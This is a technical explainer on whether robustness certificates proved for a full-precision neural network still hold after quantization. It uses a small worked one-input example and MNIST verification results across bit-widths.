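# Does robustness verified on a full-precision neural network survive quantization?

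## What does a robustness certificate promise, and what does quantization change?

Neural network verification proves mathematical statements about trained neural networks. The property it studies most is robustness, which means that no small change to a given input, such as a slight shift in the brightness of an image's pixels, alters the network's answer. Quantization compresses a network by rounding its numbers, usually 32-bit floating-point numbers, to 8 bits or fewer, so that the network needs less memory and runs on cheap integer hardware. Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021). Phones and the computers in self-driving cars run quantized networks. The proof, though, usually covers the original network rather than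 the quantized one that the device runs.

### What a certificate covers

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It takes n numbers, returns m scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the n numbers are the 784 grey values of a 28-by-28 image and the ten scores stand for the digits 0 to 9. Write f for the network and class(·) for the choice of the highest score. The network is locally robust at a sample x, with radius ε, if every input x′ satisfies

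‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

The bars denote a distance, and a radius is hard to interpret without knowing which one. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, use the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single input value, and let each pixel of an 8-bit image move by 1 or 2 grey levels. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses the Euclidean distance, with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST images whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. Moving all 784 pixels by one grey level gives a Euclidean distance of about 0.11, so Murray's ball contains every image in which each pixel moves by at most one level. It also contains images in which a single pixel has moved by 76 levels.

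A network is locally robust at a sample if it assigns the same class to every input within the radius. An input within the radius that it assigns to a different class is a counterexample. A robust prediction can still be wrong. For example, a network that classifies an image of a 9 as a 3, and does the same for every image within the radius, is robust at that sample. Evaluations therefore report both clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed samples that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share of samples that it classifies correctly everywhere within the radius.

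Much of the theory uses margins. The margin against a competing class is the winning class's score minus that class's score, and a sample is robust if every margin stays positive over the whole ball of radius ε. The ball contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one by one cannot prove robustness. A verifier instead takes a network, a sample and a radius, and returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". The answer "robust" certifies that no counterexample exists for that sample at that radius. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the report on the field's annual contest, treats each such question as a separate instance with its own time limit, and a benchmark might contain one instance for each of a hundred images. Certified accuracy is therefore a count over a test set and does not guarantee robustness on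 new images.

A sound verifier never certifies a sample that has a counterexample. A complete verifier, given enough time, either certifies the sample or finds a counterexample. Many sound tools are incomplete because they only compute bounds on the scores, and if the bounds are too loose they return "unknown", although the sample may well be robust. Complete verification is computationally demanding because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even for networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use "complete" more loosely, for any procedure that returns "true" whenever the property holds. By that definition, an attack that reports "robust" after a failed search is complete, although its answer is not a proof. Users mainly want soundness, and the contest's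 scoring reflects this by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

### Which network the proof is about

A robustness certificate is sound only for a particular mathematical description of the network, and the same trained weights can be described in several ways. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) call these descriptions interpretations in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*. The same network can run in exact real numbers, 32-bit floating point or k-bit integers, and a property that holds under one interpretation may not hold under another.

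Most verifiers analyse an idealized network that computes in real arithmetic, without rounding. They do so because a ReLU network in real arithmetic is piecewise linear, so linear programming applies to it, whereas Henzinger and colleagues judge exact methods for floating-point arithmetic extremely inefficient. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume real arithmetic without stating it, and Murray counts only a few exceptions. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is an exception according to its developers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces their claim that it stays sound under floating-point rounding.

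"Full precision" can mean three things. Szász and colleagues use it for exact real arithmetic. Writers on quantization, such as Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, use it for the network before compression, which normally means 32-bit floating point, the default number type in the main machine-learning libraries. It can also mean 64-bit floating point, which Murray uses as a high-precision reference for measuring the rounding error of 32-bit networks. The three number systems can give different results even for simple sums. In exact and 64-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it is 0 because the format cannot represent 2^24 + 1. With 2^53 in place of 2^24, the 64-bit result is also 0. The full-precision network is best understood as the 32-bit one that a developer trains and stores, and the real-arithmetic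 network as the ideal that the proof describes. The difference between the two can invalidate certificates by itself, though for ordinarily trained networks it is tiny compared with the difference that quantization introduces.

### The fixed-point update rule

A quantized network computes in fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. Giacobbe and colleagues write B for the total number of bits in a number (its bit-width) and F for the number of those bits that hold the fraction, and they call this QF arithmetic. An integer ā represents the value ā/2^F, so Q2 can express multiples of 1/4 and Q4 multiples of 1/16.

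Conversion multiplies every weight w and every bias b (the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum) by 2^F and rounds the result to an integer, giving w̄ and b̄. Each neuron then computes its output x̄ᵢ from the integers x̄ⱼ of the previous layer:

x̄ᵢ = clamp( b̄ᵢ + int( 2^(−F) · Σⱼ w̄ᵢⱼ x̄ⱼ ) ), where clamp keeps the result between 0 and 2^F · N.

The neuron first multiplies each input by its weight and sums the products. Inputs and weights both carry a scale of 2^F, so the sum carries a scale of 2^(2F). The neuron shifts the sum right by F bits to restore the scale to 2^F, which discards the fractional part. It then adds the bias and clamps the result with the integer version of ReLU-N, a ReLU with a ceiling at N. The real-arithmetic network has the same ceiling. Giacobbe and colleagues give the running sum enough bits to rule out overflow.

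Suppose a neuron has one input, x = 0.70, with weight w = 0.30 and bias b = 0.10. In real arithmetic the result is 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.31. The table shows the same neuron in four formats, with the weight, input and bias rounded to the nearest integer and the product truncated.

| Format | w̄ | x̄ | b̄ | w̄ · x̄ | after the shift | plus b̄ | value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
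| Q3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Q4 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 55 | 3 | 5 | 5/16 = 0.3125 |
| Q5 | 10 | 22 | 3 | 220 | 6 | 9 | 9/32 ≈ 0.281 |

Q4 comes within 0.0025 of the true value, and Q2 loses the signal altogether. Q4 is this close partly by luck, because rounding the bias up from 0.10 to 0.125 adds 0.025, which nearly cancels the loss of about 0.027 from truncation. Q5 has no such cancellation and ends up further from 0.31 than Q4, despite its extra bit. The deviation is the distance between the quantized output and the real-arithmetic output on the same input. In a large network, each layer receives the deviations of the layer before it and adds its own.

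Quantization loses precision in three places. Conversion rounds each weight and bias by at most half a step of 1/2^F. The input is also rounded if it does not already fit the format. Every neuron then loses up to a full step at the shift. Giacobbe and colleagues write that the loss happens only at the shift, but this is true only if the weights and biases already fit into F fractional bits, which trained weights rarely do. In the Q2 example, rounding the weight and bias changes the answer from 0.31 to 0.175 before any truncation.

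The rule is also ambiguous for negative sums, because the paper describes int(·) both as rounding towards zero and as an arithmetic right shift. In Q2, rounding towards zero turns a sum of −3 into 0, while the shift turns it into −1. A positive bias added afterwards can carry that difference through to the output.

Other quantized networks follow other rules. Henzinger and colleagues add the bias before the shift and round down. The scheme that Google engineers built for TensorFlow Lite, the company's software for running networks on phones, also adds the bias before the shift but rounds to nearest. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes this scheme, which keeps the bias in 32 bits at the scale of the sum because a rounding error in a bias enters many outputs and pushes them all the same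 way. If the Q2 neuron above keeps its bias at that finer scale, the bias becomes 2/16 instead of 0, the sum 5/16, and the output 0.25 instead of 0, even though the weights and bit-width are the same. The phrase "the 8-bit version of this network" is therefore not precise enough for a proof unless the rounding rule is also specified.

The clamp adds no error under the rule of Giacobbe and colleagues, but in general it can. Nagel and colleagues describe quantizers whose step size can be chosen and which clip any value beyond the largest representable number. A larger step clips fewer values but rounds more coarsely, and with few bits no step size avoids both errors.

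### Rounded weights and rounded activations

The rule rounds both the weights and the activations, which are the values that neurons pass to the next layer. A verifier has to treat the two very differently. The weights are fixed, so the developer rounds them once and the error is the same on every run. If only the weights are rounded, the result is another real-arithmetic network with slightly different weights, which an ordinary verifier can handle. The activations depend on the input, so the device has to round them on every run.

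In the Q2 example, the real-arithmetic neuron's output rises in a straight line from 0.10 to 0.40 as x goes from 0 to 1. With only the weight and bias rounded, the output still rises in a straight line, but from 0 to 0.25. With activations rounded too, it stays at 0 until x reaches 0.875, then jumps to 0.25. A network of such neurons computes a step function in many dimensions. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the number of flat pieces grows exponentially, so the linear-programming methods that work well on the real-arithmetic network fail.

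Engineers write the combination as WnAm, with n bits for weights and m for activations, so W4A4 rounds both to 4 bits. A model described as "running in 4 bits" may have only its weights rounded, with activations still in floating point. In that case, most consequences of the staircase do not apply.

### Quantizing after training or during it

Post-training quantization rounds a trained 32-bit network to lower precision. According to *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), a survey, the developer runs a small dataset through the network to choose clipping ranges and scale factors, then converts it with no further training. Nagel and colleagues find that this is usually enough for 8-bit networks to reach close to floating-point accuracy. It fails more often in small networks. Jacob and colleagues trace some failures to layers where the weights of one output channel span a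 range more than 100 times that of another, so a step size suited to the large weights is too coarse to preserve the small ones.

Quantization-aware training includes rounding in the training process. In the usual arrangement, described by Song and colleagues, the training program keeps a floating-point master copy of the weights, rounds it on every forward pass, and computes the error of the rounded network. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which would stop learning, so the backward pass ignores the rounding. Small updates accumulate in the master copy, and the weights settle at values where rounding does little damage.

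The choice of quantization route matters for certificates because it determines which full-precision network there is to verify. Post-training quantization starts from a network that works well and can be verified, and the quantized network approximates it. After quantization-aware training, the only candidate for an original is the full-precision master copy, which training never optimized to run unrounded. One can still verify that copy, but the certificate would describe a network that nobody intended to use.

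### A different function on fewer inputs

Quantization changes the function the network computes, as in the neuron example, and also the set of inputs over which robustness is defined. The definition above covers every real-valued x′ in the ball. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness for a k-bit network over k-bit inputs alone, so only the grid points inside the ball count. For MNIST with a radius of one grey level, that leaves at most three values per pixel, or at most 3^784 images, a number with 375 digits.

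Restricting inputs to 8-bit images cannot by itself make a network less robust. A proof for the whole ball covers every grid point in it, and an attacker who can submit only 8-bit images cannot use a counterexample that lies between grid points. Quantization also changes the function the network computes, which can create or remove counterexamples.

That argument holds only if the sample lies on the grid and the radius reaches its neighbours. Suppose a device rounds its inputs to Q2, and a certificate covers the neuron's input 0.70 with radius 0.04. Every input from 0.66 to 0.74 rounds to 0.75, which is outside the certified interval, so the device evaluates the neuron only at a point the proof does not cover. Giacobbe and colleagues avoid this by keeping the input layer at 8 bits, the original precision of the images, whatever the bit-width of the rest of the network. The inputs in their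 experiments are therefore the same at every bit-width, and any change of verdict comes from the function the network computes. Measurements other than images may have no natural grid, as Murray notes of HIGGS, a large table of numerical data.

On a grid, it matters whether the distance bound is strict. Giacobbe and colleagues admit inputs at a distance of at most ε from the sample, while Lechner and colleagues admit only those at a distance strictly below ε. The two conditions hardly differ over the real numbers, but over whole grey levels with ε = 1, the strict one admits only the sample itself, so every network counts as robust. The treatment of ties also matters, because scores that can take only multiples of 1/2^F will often be exactly equal. Lechner and colleagues give a tie to the class with the lowest index, whereas the check by Giacobbe and colleagues accepts the sample as robust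 as long as no other class scores strictly higher.

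## How can rounding create a counterexample, or remove one?

Rounding moves a network's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one class to another. This can create counterexamples by moving the boundary into the ball around a sample, or remove them by moving it out. Giacobbe and colleagues built a network small enough to follow this by hand, with one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. Fixed-point numbers with one fractional bit represent all its weights and biases exactly, so the real-arithmetic and quantized versions differ only because the activations are rounded.

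### A network with one input

The two outputs stand for two classes, top and bottom. The bottom output is the input x. The top output does not depend on x. It is computed by multiplying 1/2 by 3/2, subtracting the result from 1, multiplying by 3/2 again, and then multiplying by 8. The table shows this calculation in real arithmetic and in three fixed-point formats, where each product is truncated.

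| Step | Real arithmetic | Q3 | Q2 | Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| times 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| one minus that | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| times 3/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| times 8 (top output) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Q3 and every format with more than three fractional bits make no rounding error, because they can exactly store 3/8, the finest fraction in the chain.

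Q2 loses precision once, at the second multiplication by 3/2. It stores 1/4 as the integer 1 and 3/2 as the integer 6. Their product is 6, which becomes 1.5 after the two-bit shift and is truncated to 1, representing 1/4. The true value is 3/8, so the neuron's output is 1/8 too low. The last weight multiplies this error by 8, so the top output is 2 instead of 3.

Q1 loses precision twice. It first truncates the product 3/4 to 1/2, which is 1/4 too low. Subtracting this from 1 gives a value that is 1/4 too high. Multiplying by 3/2 increases the error to 3/8, and the second truncation lowers the value by 1/4, leaving it 1/8 too high. The last weight turns that into an output of 4. The output is too high even though truncation only lowered positive products, because a negative weight comes between the first truncation and the output.

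The update rule's ambiguity about negative sums does not matter in this network. The only negative products come from the subtraction and are whole multiples of the step size, so the rule discards nothing under either reading.

Since the top output is a constant and the bottom output is x, the network classifies x as "top" below a single threshold and "bottom" above it. The threshold is 3 in real arithmetic and in Q3, but 2 in Q2 and 4 in Q1. The two outputs tie at the threshold, and the check by Giacobbe and colleagues does not count a tie as a counterexample.

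### Created, removed and non-transferring counterexamples

Consider first the sample x = 3/2. All four versions put it in class top, since 3/2 is below 2, 3 and 4. With a radius of 1, the inputs run from 1/2 to 5/2. The real-arithmetic network is robust on this interval, because 5/2 is still below 3, and a verifier can certify it. Q2 has its threshold at 2, so the inputs 9/4 and 5/2 both fool it. These are created counterexamples. (The printed paper compares the bottom output with 3/8 and 1/2 at this point, which are the values before the multiplication by 8. The comparison should be with 3 and 4.)

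The real-arithmetic margin shrinks to 1/2 at the edge of the ball, where x = 5/2, and truncation lowers the top output of Q2 by 1. A small enough deviation or a wide enough margin would not have changed the verdict, and a proof can be carried over to a quantized network using conditions of this kind.

All four versions put the sample x = 9/2 in class bottom. With a radius of 2, the inputs run from 5/2 to 13/2. The real-arithmetic network is attackable, because any x from 5/2 up to but not including 3 is put in class top. Q3 is attackable at the four inputs it can represent in that range. Q1, with its threshold at 4, is attackable at 5/2, 3 and 7/2. Q2 is robust because truncation has removed the counterexamples: its top output is 2, which is below even the smallest input, 5/2. A verifier that analysed the real-arithmetic network would correctly refuse to certify it, but a developer who applied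 that result to Q2 would discard a version that is robust at this sample.

| Sample | Inputs | Real arithmetic | Q3 | Q2 | Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2, class top, radius 1 | 1/2 to 5/2 | robust | robust | attackable | robust |
| 9/2, class bottom, radius 2 | 5/2 to 13/2 | attackable | attackable | robust | attackable |

Even when two versions of a network are both attackable, an attack on one need not transfer to the other. At the sample 9/2, the input 7/2 fools Q1, whose threshold is 4, but not Q3, whose threshold is 3. The same can happen between the real-arithmetic network and a quantized one. At the sample 3/2 with a radius of 3, the inputs reach up to 9/2. The input 7/2 fools the real-arithmetic network but not Q1, which is fooled at 9/2. An engineer who replays the verifier's counterexample on the device and sees the correct answer therefore cannot conclude that the device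 is robust.

Giacobbe and colleagues call a created counterexample a "false negative" and a removed one a "false positive", and they use "invalid attack" for an attack that does not transfer. "Positive" means that the analysis of the real-arithmetic network finds an attack. The labels are easy to misread because many readers will think of a certificate as the positive result. The paper's introduction also once calls removed counterexamples false negatives, though its later definitions are consistent.

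A created counterexample makes the certificate unsound for the device. A removed one means that verification rejects a usable network. If an attack does not transfer, the verdict is still right, but the attack is useless as evidence for it on the device. This last case matters most when someone wants the changed answer to carry over, as with recourse. Recourse is a change to the input that turns a model's decision into the one a person wants, such as an approval instead of a rejection. Mathematically, it resembles a counterexample. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) proves that recourse found on the full-precision model stays valid after quantization if the desired class wins by a large enough margin. If the margin is small, the quantized model may keep the old decision, even though the person has changed their circumstances to get a new one.

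### Why more bits do not always help

The example shows that robustness is not monotone in the number of bits, since a sample that is robust at one bit-width can be attackable at a higher one. The weight 8 needs four bits for its whole part and one for its sign, so Q1, Q2 and Q3 correspond to total bit-widths of 6, 7 and 8. At the sample 3/2, the 6-bit and 8-bit networks are robust but the 7-bit network is attackable. At 9/2, only the 7-bit network is robust. Robustness at a given bit-width therefore cannot be inferred from tests at the bit-widths on either side of it.

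All the versions classify both samples correctly, so a developer who compared their accuracy only on unperturbed inputs would see no difference.

An extra fractional bit halves the largest error that a single rounding can make. This limit applies only to the size of the error, and a verdict also depends on its direction. In the example, Q1's top output is exactly 1 too high, which helps samples in class top and hurts samples in class bottom, while Q2's is exactly 1 too low, which has the opposite effect.

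Truncating a single positive number is monotone, since each extra bit either leaves the result unchanged or moves it up towards the true value. The order breaks only because of the weight of −1 in the middle of the chain. Rounding to the nearest representable number is non-monotone even for a single value, as Giacobbe and colleagues show with 5/16. It becomes 1/2 in Q1 (too high), 1/4 in Q2 (too low) and 3/8 in Q3 (too high again). The Q3 result assumes that ties round up, because 5/16 lies exactly halfway between 1/4 and 3/8. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, use the other common convention, which rounds ties to the even integer and gives 1/4. The sequence is still not monotone, because the value rises to 5/16 in Q4, which stores it exactly.

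With rounding to nearest, the network's top output is 0 in Q1, 4 in Q2 and 3 in Q3, under either convention for ties. Q1 now rounds 3/4 up to 1, so the subtraction gives 0, and the later steps cannot change that. Q2 rounds 3/8 up to 1/2, whereas truncation rounded it down to 1/4.

Switching from truncation to rounding to nearest changes the verdicts. The sample 3/2 with radius 1 was attackable in Q2 under truncation and is now robust there, but Q1 now misclassifies the sample itself. For the sample 9/2 with radius 1, the real-arithmetic network, Q1 and Q3 are robust, but Q2 is attackable, for instance at 7/2. A better rounding rule therefore removes some of the counterexamples that quantization created and introduces others. A sample can also be robust on one device and attackable on another with the same weights and bit-width, if the two devices round differently. *The Complexity of Verifying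 Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) treats the rounding mode as part of the arithmetic, along with the number of bits and the overflow rule.

This is consistent with a general tendency for coarser networks to be less robust. Zhang, Song and Sun suspect such a tendency ("the fewer bits, the less robust") in *QEBVerif* (2022), where they checked a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of the same network. Their explanation is that a small change to the input can push a hidden neuron over a rounding step, and with few bits the steps are large, so the change grows as it passes through the network. This mechanism is absent from the example because the perturbation never enters the chain where the rounding happens. The tendency also concerns the share of robust samples in a large set, and that share can fall steadily with fewer bits while individual samples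 switch back and forth between robust and non-robust.

### What one small network can prove

The two samples on this single network refute four general rules: that a certificate for the real-arithmetic network also holds for its quantized versions, that a certificate for a quantized version also holds for the real-arithmetic network, that a certificate at one bit-width also holds at higher bit-widths, and that it also holds at lower ones. A more careful proof for the real-arithmetic network would not make these rules true, because the proof in the example is already perfect.

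The example uses at most three fractional bits, and its Q3 version agrees with real arithmetic, but the construction extends to any precision. A chain that starts with 3/2, halves it F times and then doubles it F + 1 times returns 3 in real arithmetic. The bottom output stays equal to x. In QF, the last halving should give 3/2^(F+1), which needs one more fractional bit than the format has. Truncation cuts it to 2/2^(F+1), and the doublings return 2. The sample 3/2 with radius 1 is then robust in real arithmetic and attackable in QF, whether F is 2 or 16. Rounding to nearest returns 4 instead, which creates a counterexample at the sample 9/2 with radius 1. So no fixed number of bits is safe for all networks, although a given network may well have a safe bit-width.

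The example doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks, because Giacobbe and colleagues chose the weights so that a loss of 1/8 would grow into a whole unit and picked samples for which a whole unit decides the answer. They write that rounding makes the robustness of the different versions "independent of one another". This is right in the logical sense that no verdict implies another, but it should not be read as a claim of statistical independence. On the MNIST classifier they trained, the verdicts for the real-arithmetic and quantized versions agreed on most samples at every bit-width they tested.

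The example is also unusual because rounding affects only one of its two outputs. In a trained classifier, rounding affects all of them, so the margin is a difference between two rounded numbers. The two errors partly cancel if they have the same sign and add up if they have opposite signs, so the error of the winning class alone is not enough to predict the verdict.

### When the attack falls between grid points

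The threshold moved in all these cases, but a verdict can also change when the threshold stays the same, because the quantized network can represent fewer inputs. The Q3 version isolates this effect, since it computes the same two outputs as the real-arithmetic network on every input that Q3 can represent.

For the sample 3/2 with a radius of 1.6, the largest allowed input is 3.1. The real-arithmetic network is attackable, for example at x = 3.05, where the bottom output exceeds 3. Q3 can represent only multiples of 1/8. The multiples nearest to 3.05 are 3, which is a tie and goes to class top, and 3.125, which is outside the radius, so Q3 has no counterexample. The same happens for every radius above 1.5 and below 1.625. Rounding the activations doesn't cause this, and a verifier that searched only multiples of 1/8 would have certified the real-arithmetic network as well.

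The tie matters here. Under the lowest-index rule, x = 3 would be a counterexample if the developer had listed the bottom output first.

The result also depends on who does the rounding. If an attacker has to submit a Q3 number, the sample is robust. But the input may instead come from a sensor, with the device rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/8. A reading of 3.05 then becomes 3, which is harmless, but a reading of 3.1, which is within the radius, becomes 3.125 and fools the network, so the counterexample remains. The analysis by Debbas and colleagues covers the sensor case. They round the corners of the input region to the grid before propagating it through the quantized network, so an upper end of 3.1 becomes 3.125 and the region includes the counterexample. Alsmann and colleagues ask only about inputs that the format can represent, but they also convert the constraints that define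 the region, so whether "at most 3.1" admits 3.125 depends on the rounding mode. A claim that quantization removed a counterexample is incomplete unless it states how the inputs and the region are rounded.

Rounding the input to an image classifier can also remove a counterexample, even when the network is not quantized. An image file stores each pixel as an integer from 0 to 255, and software rescales these integers to real numbers before the network receives them. An attack algorithm usually searches over the real numbers, so its result may stop working when someone saves it as an image. Carlini and Wagner described this early, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their algorithm ignores the integer constraint while it searches and rounds each pixel at the end. Where rounding damaged an attack, they restored it by changing one pixel at a time to another integer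 value, and this search never failed. Their attacks changed the images so little that they could not ignore the effect of rounding. Rounding most easily removes an attack that has only just crossed the decision boundary, like x = 3.05 above.

Their success does not show that the grid is harmless. An image with hundreds of pixels has an enormous number of grid points near any attack, while the toy network's input has one on each side. A search for the smallest change that works can also accept a slightly larger one. But a robustness certificate has a fixed radius, and the repaired attack may lie outside it.

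Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) found in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* that attacks often lost much of their success when their results were converted to integer images. They analysed 35 published attack methods and judged 29 to be affected. They also measured the success rates of 20 open-source attack tools before and after conversion. Fourteen tools lost some of their success, eight of them by more than 50%, and in the worst cases a rate of 100% could fall to 10%. Tuning the input parameters avoided the problem for one of the fourteen and eased it for three more. The tools date from 2019 or earlier, and the figures reflect how the tools were written more than how robust the classifiers were. An attack that searches the integers directly can succeed where a rounded one fails, and their own algorithm, which does this, succeeded in close to 100% of cases.

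A comparison between a real-arithmetic network and a quantized one can mix the effect of rounding inside the network with the effect of restricting inputs to 8-bit images. Giacobbe and colleagues obtained their real-arithmetic verdicts from Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks that reasons over the real numbers, and their quantized verdicts from a search over 8-bit images. Some of the attacks that Reluplex found may lie between two grey levels. Such an attack would count as removed by quantization even if the quantized network computed almost the same function. Counterexamples created by quantization do not have this ambiguity, because a proof for the whole ball already covers every grid point in it, so they must come from rounding inside the network.

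## How often does the verdict change, and how does it depend on the number of bits?

Measuring how often rounding changes a trained network's verdicts requires exact verdicts for every sample on both the real-arithmetic network and the quantized network. Giacobbe and colleagues collected these for an MNIST digit classifier.

### The MNIST experiment

The paper's classifier has two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and ten outputs. The paper counts 890 neurons, but 784 of those are input pixels, so only 106 perform computation. The team trained the network in 32-bit floating point, reaching 94.7% test accuracy, and then rounded it to total bit-widths from 6 to 10 without further training. Four bits of each number hold the sign and the whole part, and the rest hold the fraction, so the 6-bit network uses Q2 and the 10-bit network uses Q6.

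The team tested the first 300 images of the test set, with a radius of one grey level for the first 200 and two grey levels for the other 100. They used Reluplex to verify the real-arithmetic network. For the quantized networks, they translated every integer operation into a logical formula over bits and used Boolector, a general-purpose solver, to search for an image within the radius that changes the network's answer. If the solver proves that no such image exists, the sample is robust. Both methods are exact in principle, so a disagreement between them comes from the networks and not from loose bounds. The one exception is rounding errors inside Reluplex, which the team leaves aside. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, leaving 244 with verdicts for the real-arithmetic network and all five quantized ones.

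Giacobbe and colleagues report only percentages. The counts in the table are calculated from those percentages, each of which corresponds to a whole number of images out of 244.

| Network | Classified correctly | Robust | Counterexamples created | Counterexamples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits (Q2) | 179 (73.4%) | 170 (69.7%) | 61 (25.0%) | 8 (3.3%) |
| 7 bits (Q3) | 224 (91.8%) | 211 (86.5%) | 16 (6.6%) | 4 (1.6%) |
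| 8 bits (Q4) | 225 (92.2%) | 217 (88.9%) | 7 (2.9%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| 9 bits (Q5) | 230 (94.3%) | 223 (91.4%) | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| 10 bits (Q6) | 233 (95.5%) | 223 (91.4%) | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Real arithmetic | 231 (94.7%) | 223 (91.4%) | – | – |

The last two columns count images whose verdict differs from the real-arithmetic one. The verdicts differ on 69 images at 6 bits, 20 at 7 bits, 8 at 8 bits, and 2 each at 9 and 10 bits.

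The percentages in the table are shares of all 244 samples, but someone who holds a certificate wants to know what share of certificates fail on the device. Reluplex certified 223 samples. Of these certificates, 27% fail at 6 bits, 7% at 7 bits, 3% at 8 bits and 0.4% at 9 and 10 bits (again calculated here). Rejections are proportionally less reliable than certificates. Of the 21 samples that were attackable in real arithmetic, 8 (38%) were robust at 6 bits.

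The 0.4% at 9 and 10 bits is one image in each direction, too few to estimate a rate. If the 223 certified images were a random sample, one failure would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2.5%. The removed counterexample may lie between two grey levels.

### Wrong answers and successful attacks

A certificate can fail on the device in two ways. The quantized network may classify the original image correctly but misclassify another image within the radius, or it may misclassify the original image itself. The second failure can happen without an attacker, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal it.

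Misclassified and attackable images are hard to separate in the published figures because the data do not quite match the stated definition. Under the formula that Giacobbe and colleagues give, a sample that the network consistently gets wrong counts as robust. The numbers instead fit a reading in which a misclassified sample counts as attackable. From real arithmetic to 6 bits, the number of misclassified images rises from 13 to 65, and the number of attackable images rises from 21 to 74. If the two quantities were separate, there would be little reason for them to rise so closely together.

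On that reading, most certificates that fail at 6 bits belong to images that the network misclassifies even without perturbation. The 6-bit network misclassifies 65 images. Reluplex had already rejected at most 13 of these, since only 13 samples are attackable in both versions, so at least 52 of the 61 failed certificates belong to misclassified images. At 7 bits, the same reasoning shows only that at least 3 of the 16 failures are of this kind, and at 8 bits it shows nothing.

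Samples that the network classifies correctly but an attacker can flip are about equally common at every bit width. There are 9 at 6 bits, 13 at 7, 8 at 8, 7 at 9, 10 at 10, and 8 in real arithmetic, which is 3 to 5% of the samples. The paper's text gives this gap between clean and robust accuracy as 3 to 4%, but its table shows 5.3 percentage points at 7 bits. The gap is probably this steady partly because the radius is only one or two grey levels out of 255. A shift of the decision boundary that reaches the edge of such a small ball will often reach its centre as well.

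This weakens Giacobbe and colleagues' conclusion that acceptable robustness takes more bits than accuracy tests suggest. They base it on clean accuracy passing 90% at 7 bits and robust accuracy only at 9. But robust accuracy is lower than clean accuracy even in real arithmetic, so it will usually need more bits to reach any fixed threshold. Compared with their real-arithmetic values, both are about 2.5 points lower at 8 bits and within half a point at 9. Robust accuracy lags noticeably only at 7 bits, where it is 4.9 points lower, against 2.9 for clean accuracy. So for this network, an accuracy test would have given fair warning of most of the lost certificates, though it could not have shown which correctly classified images were no longer safe.

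### The 56 missing images and the attacks that did not transfer

The experiment dropped almost a fifth of its images because of timeouts, and these are unlikely to be typical. It is easy to prove robustness for an image far from any decision boundary and easy to attack one right beside a boundary, so the slow cases lie in between. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a later exact verifier for quantized networks, finished the fewest tasks when the radius was close to the distance at which samples stop being robust. Those are also the samples whose verdict a little rounding can change. The share of changed verdicts was therefore probably higher among all 300 images than among the 244 that finished, but the size of the difference is unknown.

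For images that could be attacked in both the full-precision and the quantized network, Giacobbe and colleagues checked whether the attack found by Reluplex also fooled the quantized one. It failed for 1 of 13 images at 6 bits (8%), 1 of 17 at 7 bits (6%), 2 of 20 at 8 bits (10%), and 4 of 20 at both 9 and 10 bits (20%). They conclude that attacks need to be more targeted as precision rises, but counts this small are weak evidence of a trend. Misclassification may also explain part of the increase. When a quantized network already gets the original image wrong, nearly any nearby image counts as an attack, and such errors are most common at 6 bits.

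### Robustness at equal accuracy

The MNIST experiment can't show whether fewer bits make a network easier to attack at the same clean accuracy, because clean accuracy collapsed at 6 bits. Two other comparisons come closer to testing this.

Zhang and colleagues used quantization-aware training to produce separate MNIST networks at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits for each of three layouts: one hidden layer of 64 neurons, one of 100, and two of 64 and 32. All twelve networks classified between 96.8% and 97.6% of the test images correctly, and accuracy within a layout varied by at most 0.3 percentage points across bit-widths. For each network, they discarded the images it misclassified, so every remaining failure was a real counterexample. They then checked up to 100 images (50 for the third layout) at each radius from 2 to 30 grey levels.

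In all three layouts, networks with more bits were robust on more samples at the same radius. For the 64-neuron layout, the largest whole number of grey levels at which a sample stayed robust averaged 5 at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits. The two networks' accuracies were 96.80% and 97.08%, so a developer who compared only accuracy would not have known that one tolerated almost twice the perturbation on average.

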